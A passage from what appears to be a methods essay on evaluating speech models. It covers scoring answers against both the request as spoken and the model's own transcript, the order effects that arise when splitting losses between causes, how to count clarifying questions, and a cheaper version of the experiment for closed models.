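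This works best when the model answers from its own transcript, because the evaluator knows what text the model received. Suppose 425 of the 500 transcripts preserve the request and 75 change it. For the 425, the transcript requires the same thing as the spoken request. For the other 75, someone writes down what the transcript requires without seeing the model's answer, which might influence how they interpret an ambiguous transcript.

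| Answers from the model's own transcripts | Passes as heard | Fails as heard |
|---|---|---|
| **Passes as meant** | 395 | 5 |
| **Fails as meant** | 35 | 65 |

The model scores 80% when judged against the requests as meant and 86% against the requests as heard. In 35 of the 100 failures, the model correctly followed the request in its transcript. The other 65 are instruction-following failures, but in 25 of them the transcript had also changed the request, so fixing only speech recognition or only instruction following might not have been enough.

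The five answers that satisfy only the instruction as the speaker meant it suggest that the model repaired the recognition error, perhaps because the rest of the request made the missing word obvious. They could also have passed by luck. An answer can satisfy both the intended and the transcribed instruction even if the transcript is wrong. For example, a 60-word reply is long enough whether the minimum is fifteen words or fifty.

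Readers should treat the 86% score with some caution because a misheard request can be easier to follow than the original. If the transcript drops "in capital letters", the model has one fewer constraint to meet. Some transcripts will be too garbled to express any request. The evaluator should count these separately instead of guessing what a correct answer would be. Mishra and colleagues similarly mark a criterion as "not applicable" if a call gives the model no opportunity to meet it.

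Double scoring is less certain when the model answers the recording itself, because its transcript is only a hypothesis about what it heard. If the transcript has "fifty" instead of "fifteen" and the model answers the recording with exactly fifty items, mishearing is the obvious explanation. If the request is for three fruits but no bananas, a banana in the answer is weaker evidence of mishearing, because the model might include one even if it heard the request correctly. The evaluator can check how often the model includes a banana when given the same request in writing.

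No published study appears to score the same answers both ways, though several come close. Mishra and colleagues record both what a simulated caller meant and the damaged text the model received, but their judge rates whether the model repaired the damage, not whether it followed the damaged request. Only 10 of their 490 scenarios contain recognition errors, and another 43 split one sentence into several messages.

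Wang and colleagues edited single words in requests to a software assistant and scored every command against the original request. Their edits turned 216 correct commands into wrong ones, and in 103 of these the assistant chose the right tool but gave it a wrong value. If an edit changed 22 to 32 and the assistant set the thermostat to 32, it followed the text it received. Scoring the 103 commands against the edited requests would show how often the assistant did this.

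Bogavelli and colleagues use one standard for pipelines and the other for speech models. *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* has an error label for answers to a different question than the one asked, but the label doesn't show whether the model answered the question it heard.

Following a misheard request isn't always good behavior. A customer-service agent that changes a booking after mishearing its code has followed the request as heard, but a careful agent would have confirmed the code first. If the agent's instructions require confirmation, the evaluator should separately score whether the agent asked for it.

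### Why not keep only the requests the model heard?

The model passes 86% of the 500 spoken requests when it receives their exact text. Discarding the 75 requests with changed transcripts and scoring the rest would be simpler, but it would give a higher pass rate of 90.6%, since the model passes 385 of the other 425 from its own transcripts.

The difference arises because requests the model hears correctly also tend to be easier to follow. In this example, the model passes 45 of the 75 misheard requests, or 60%, when given the correct text. Long requests with several numbers and exceptions are more likely to be misheard. Discarding the misheard requests would make the model seem better at following instructions than it is.

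This also distorts comparisons between models. A model that recognizes speech poorly would be scored on only the shortest and clearest requests, while one that recognizes it well would be scored on nearly all of them. To examine correctly recognized requests, an evaluator needs to score every model on the same ones, both as speech and as exact text. Wang and colleagues avoided a similar problem by choosing which requests to edit before running any model.

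### The split depends on how the evaluator measures it

The apparent size of each step's effect can depend on the order of the steps. In the example, the evaluator changes the wording first, then the form of the input. Suppose people also read the original written requests aloud word for word, and the model scores 82% on those recordings.

| | Text | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| **Written wording** | 90% | 82% |
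| **Spoken wording** | 86% | 74% |

Spoken wording lowers the score by 4 points in text but by 8 in recordings. Replacing text with audio lowers it by 8 points with the written wording and by 12 with the spoken wording. Hesitant speech might be harder both to recognize and to interpret, so the two problems make each other worse. The share of the drop attributed to each cause depends on which change is made first, and neither order is the correct one. An evaluator who can run the extra condition should report all four scores.

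The split between the hearing step and the remaining loss is also uncertain, because a model's transcript may be more or less accurate than what the model uses when it answers. If the transcript is more accurate, the 6 points for hearing are too low and the remaining loss is too high; if it is less accurate, for instance because the model tidied up the speech, the reverse is true.

The format of the input can change how many failures an experiment attributes to each cause. Lau and colleagues found that one small model scored 2.1 points higher on extracted text than on the original when the text came from ordinary pictures, but 2.9 points lower when it came from square ones. The result of a similar experiment with speech would apply only to the recordings and transcription prompt used.

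### When the model asks a question

Sometimes a model will respond to a request with a clarifying question, such as "Did you say with or without bananas?" Suppose it does this for 20 of the 130 recordings that it doesn't pass. Its score is 74% if questions count as failures, 77.1% if the evaluator excludes them and 78% if they count as passes. A model that always asked a question would get a perfect score if questions counted as passes, but counting them only as failures would penalize a model for checking words it hadn't recognized properly.

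The evaluator should therefore report 370 passes, 110 failures and 20 clarifying questions. The evaluator then gives each question a short prepared answer and scores the model's next reply. If 16 of the 20 replies pass, the score after clarification is 77.2%.

It also matters whether the model's question asks for the information it needs. A model that missed the word "without" and asks how many fruits to list still doesn't have that information. If it asks the same question after receiving the exact text, misheard speech isn't the reason. In some of Mangla's scenarios, noise covers the name of a drug, and the correct action is to ask the speaker to repeat it.

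In *Proactive for Uncertainty*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much it helps a pipeline to ask the user clarifying questions. Their system looks for likely errors in the transcript and tries to identify the cause of each. It might ask the user to repeat a word if noise obscured it, or to spell a name if it was unfamiliar. A judge scored the final answers to two sets of requests on a scale from 0 to 100.

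| Text that the language model receives | OpenHermes | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Correct text | 86.7 | 84.5 |
| Transcript of clean speech | 86.0 | 83.9 |
| Transcript of distorted speech | 75.3 | 69.1 |
| The same after up to three rounds of questions | 82.7 | 82.5 |

The questions recovered most of the loss, but the simulated user was a language model that knew the intended request and answered in a clear synthetic voice. In a separate test with Indian-accented English, about a third of the improvement in WER disappeared when the answers had the original speaker's accent. Less cooperative simulated users made no clear difference to the answer scores, though real users might lose patience sooner.

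The final score alone would favor a system that asks about everything. In *Ask, Don't Guess*, Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi (2026) therefore penalize each interruption and each word the speaker has to repeat. They also point out that repetition doesn't resolve every error. If a recognizer confuses two words that sound the same, hearing the word again may not help. An evaluation should at least report the number of questions the system asks alongside its score.

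### Closed models and a cheaper version

This experiment requires a model that accepts both text and audio, but the evaluator doesn't need access to its weights. Mangla could run 23 of 28 speech models on transcripts as well as recordings, including seven of nine commercial models for live conversation. The other five offered no way to enter the transcript. With such a model, an evaluator can still compare different recordings of the same request, but can't use this experiment to separate mishearing from a failure to follow instructions.

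An evaluator using a commercial service also can't be sure that the same model handles text and audio, or that the company won't update it during the experiment. Running the four conditions in mixed order over a few days prevents an update from affecting only one of them.

If a model accepts text but doesn't produce reliable transcripts, a pipeline can provide a rough estimate of the loss from mishearing. Mangla compared the change from text to audio in each speech model with the same change in a pipeline, to test whether the models responded to tone and background sounds. Subtracting the pipeline's loss from the speech model's gives the extra loss from speech, as in the comparison of LLaMA-Omni with its matched pipeline. If the speech model falls from 86% to 74% and the pipeline from 84% to 79%, the extra loss is 12 − 5, or 7 points. The two systems don't need equal scores on text, but the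 calculation assumes that recognition errors lower their audio scores by the same amount. If the pipeline recognises speech better than the speech model does, some of the 7 points are still due to mishearing.

The full experiment, with five runs of four conditions, requires 10,000 answers and 2,500 transcripts. A smaller version could run 300 requests three times each as exact text and as a recording. That takes 1,800 answers, plus one transcript of each recording for double scoring. If 18% of the results changed between text and audio, even a single run would usually detect a gap of about 7 percentage points. This version can't measure the effect of wording or separate the loss due to mishearing from the rest of the gap, but it can identify answers that follow a misheard request. The transcripts should cover passes as well as failures, so that the evaluator can compare how often the transcripts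 in each group contain errors.

Software such as *evalci* (2026) can calculate the sample size and handle grouped requests and multiple comparisons. Other researchers can check those calculations only if the evaluator publishes the result of every run for every request, labeled by template and speaker. They also need the recordings, both kinds of transcript, the prompts, the model version and the dates of the runs. The published data should also include excluded requests and the reason for each exclusion, because leaving out the hardest recordings could raise the score as much as better speech recognition would.
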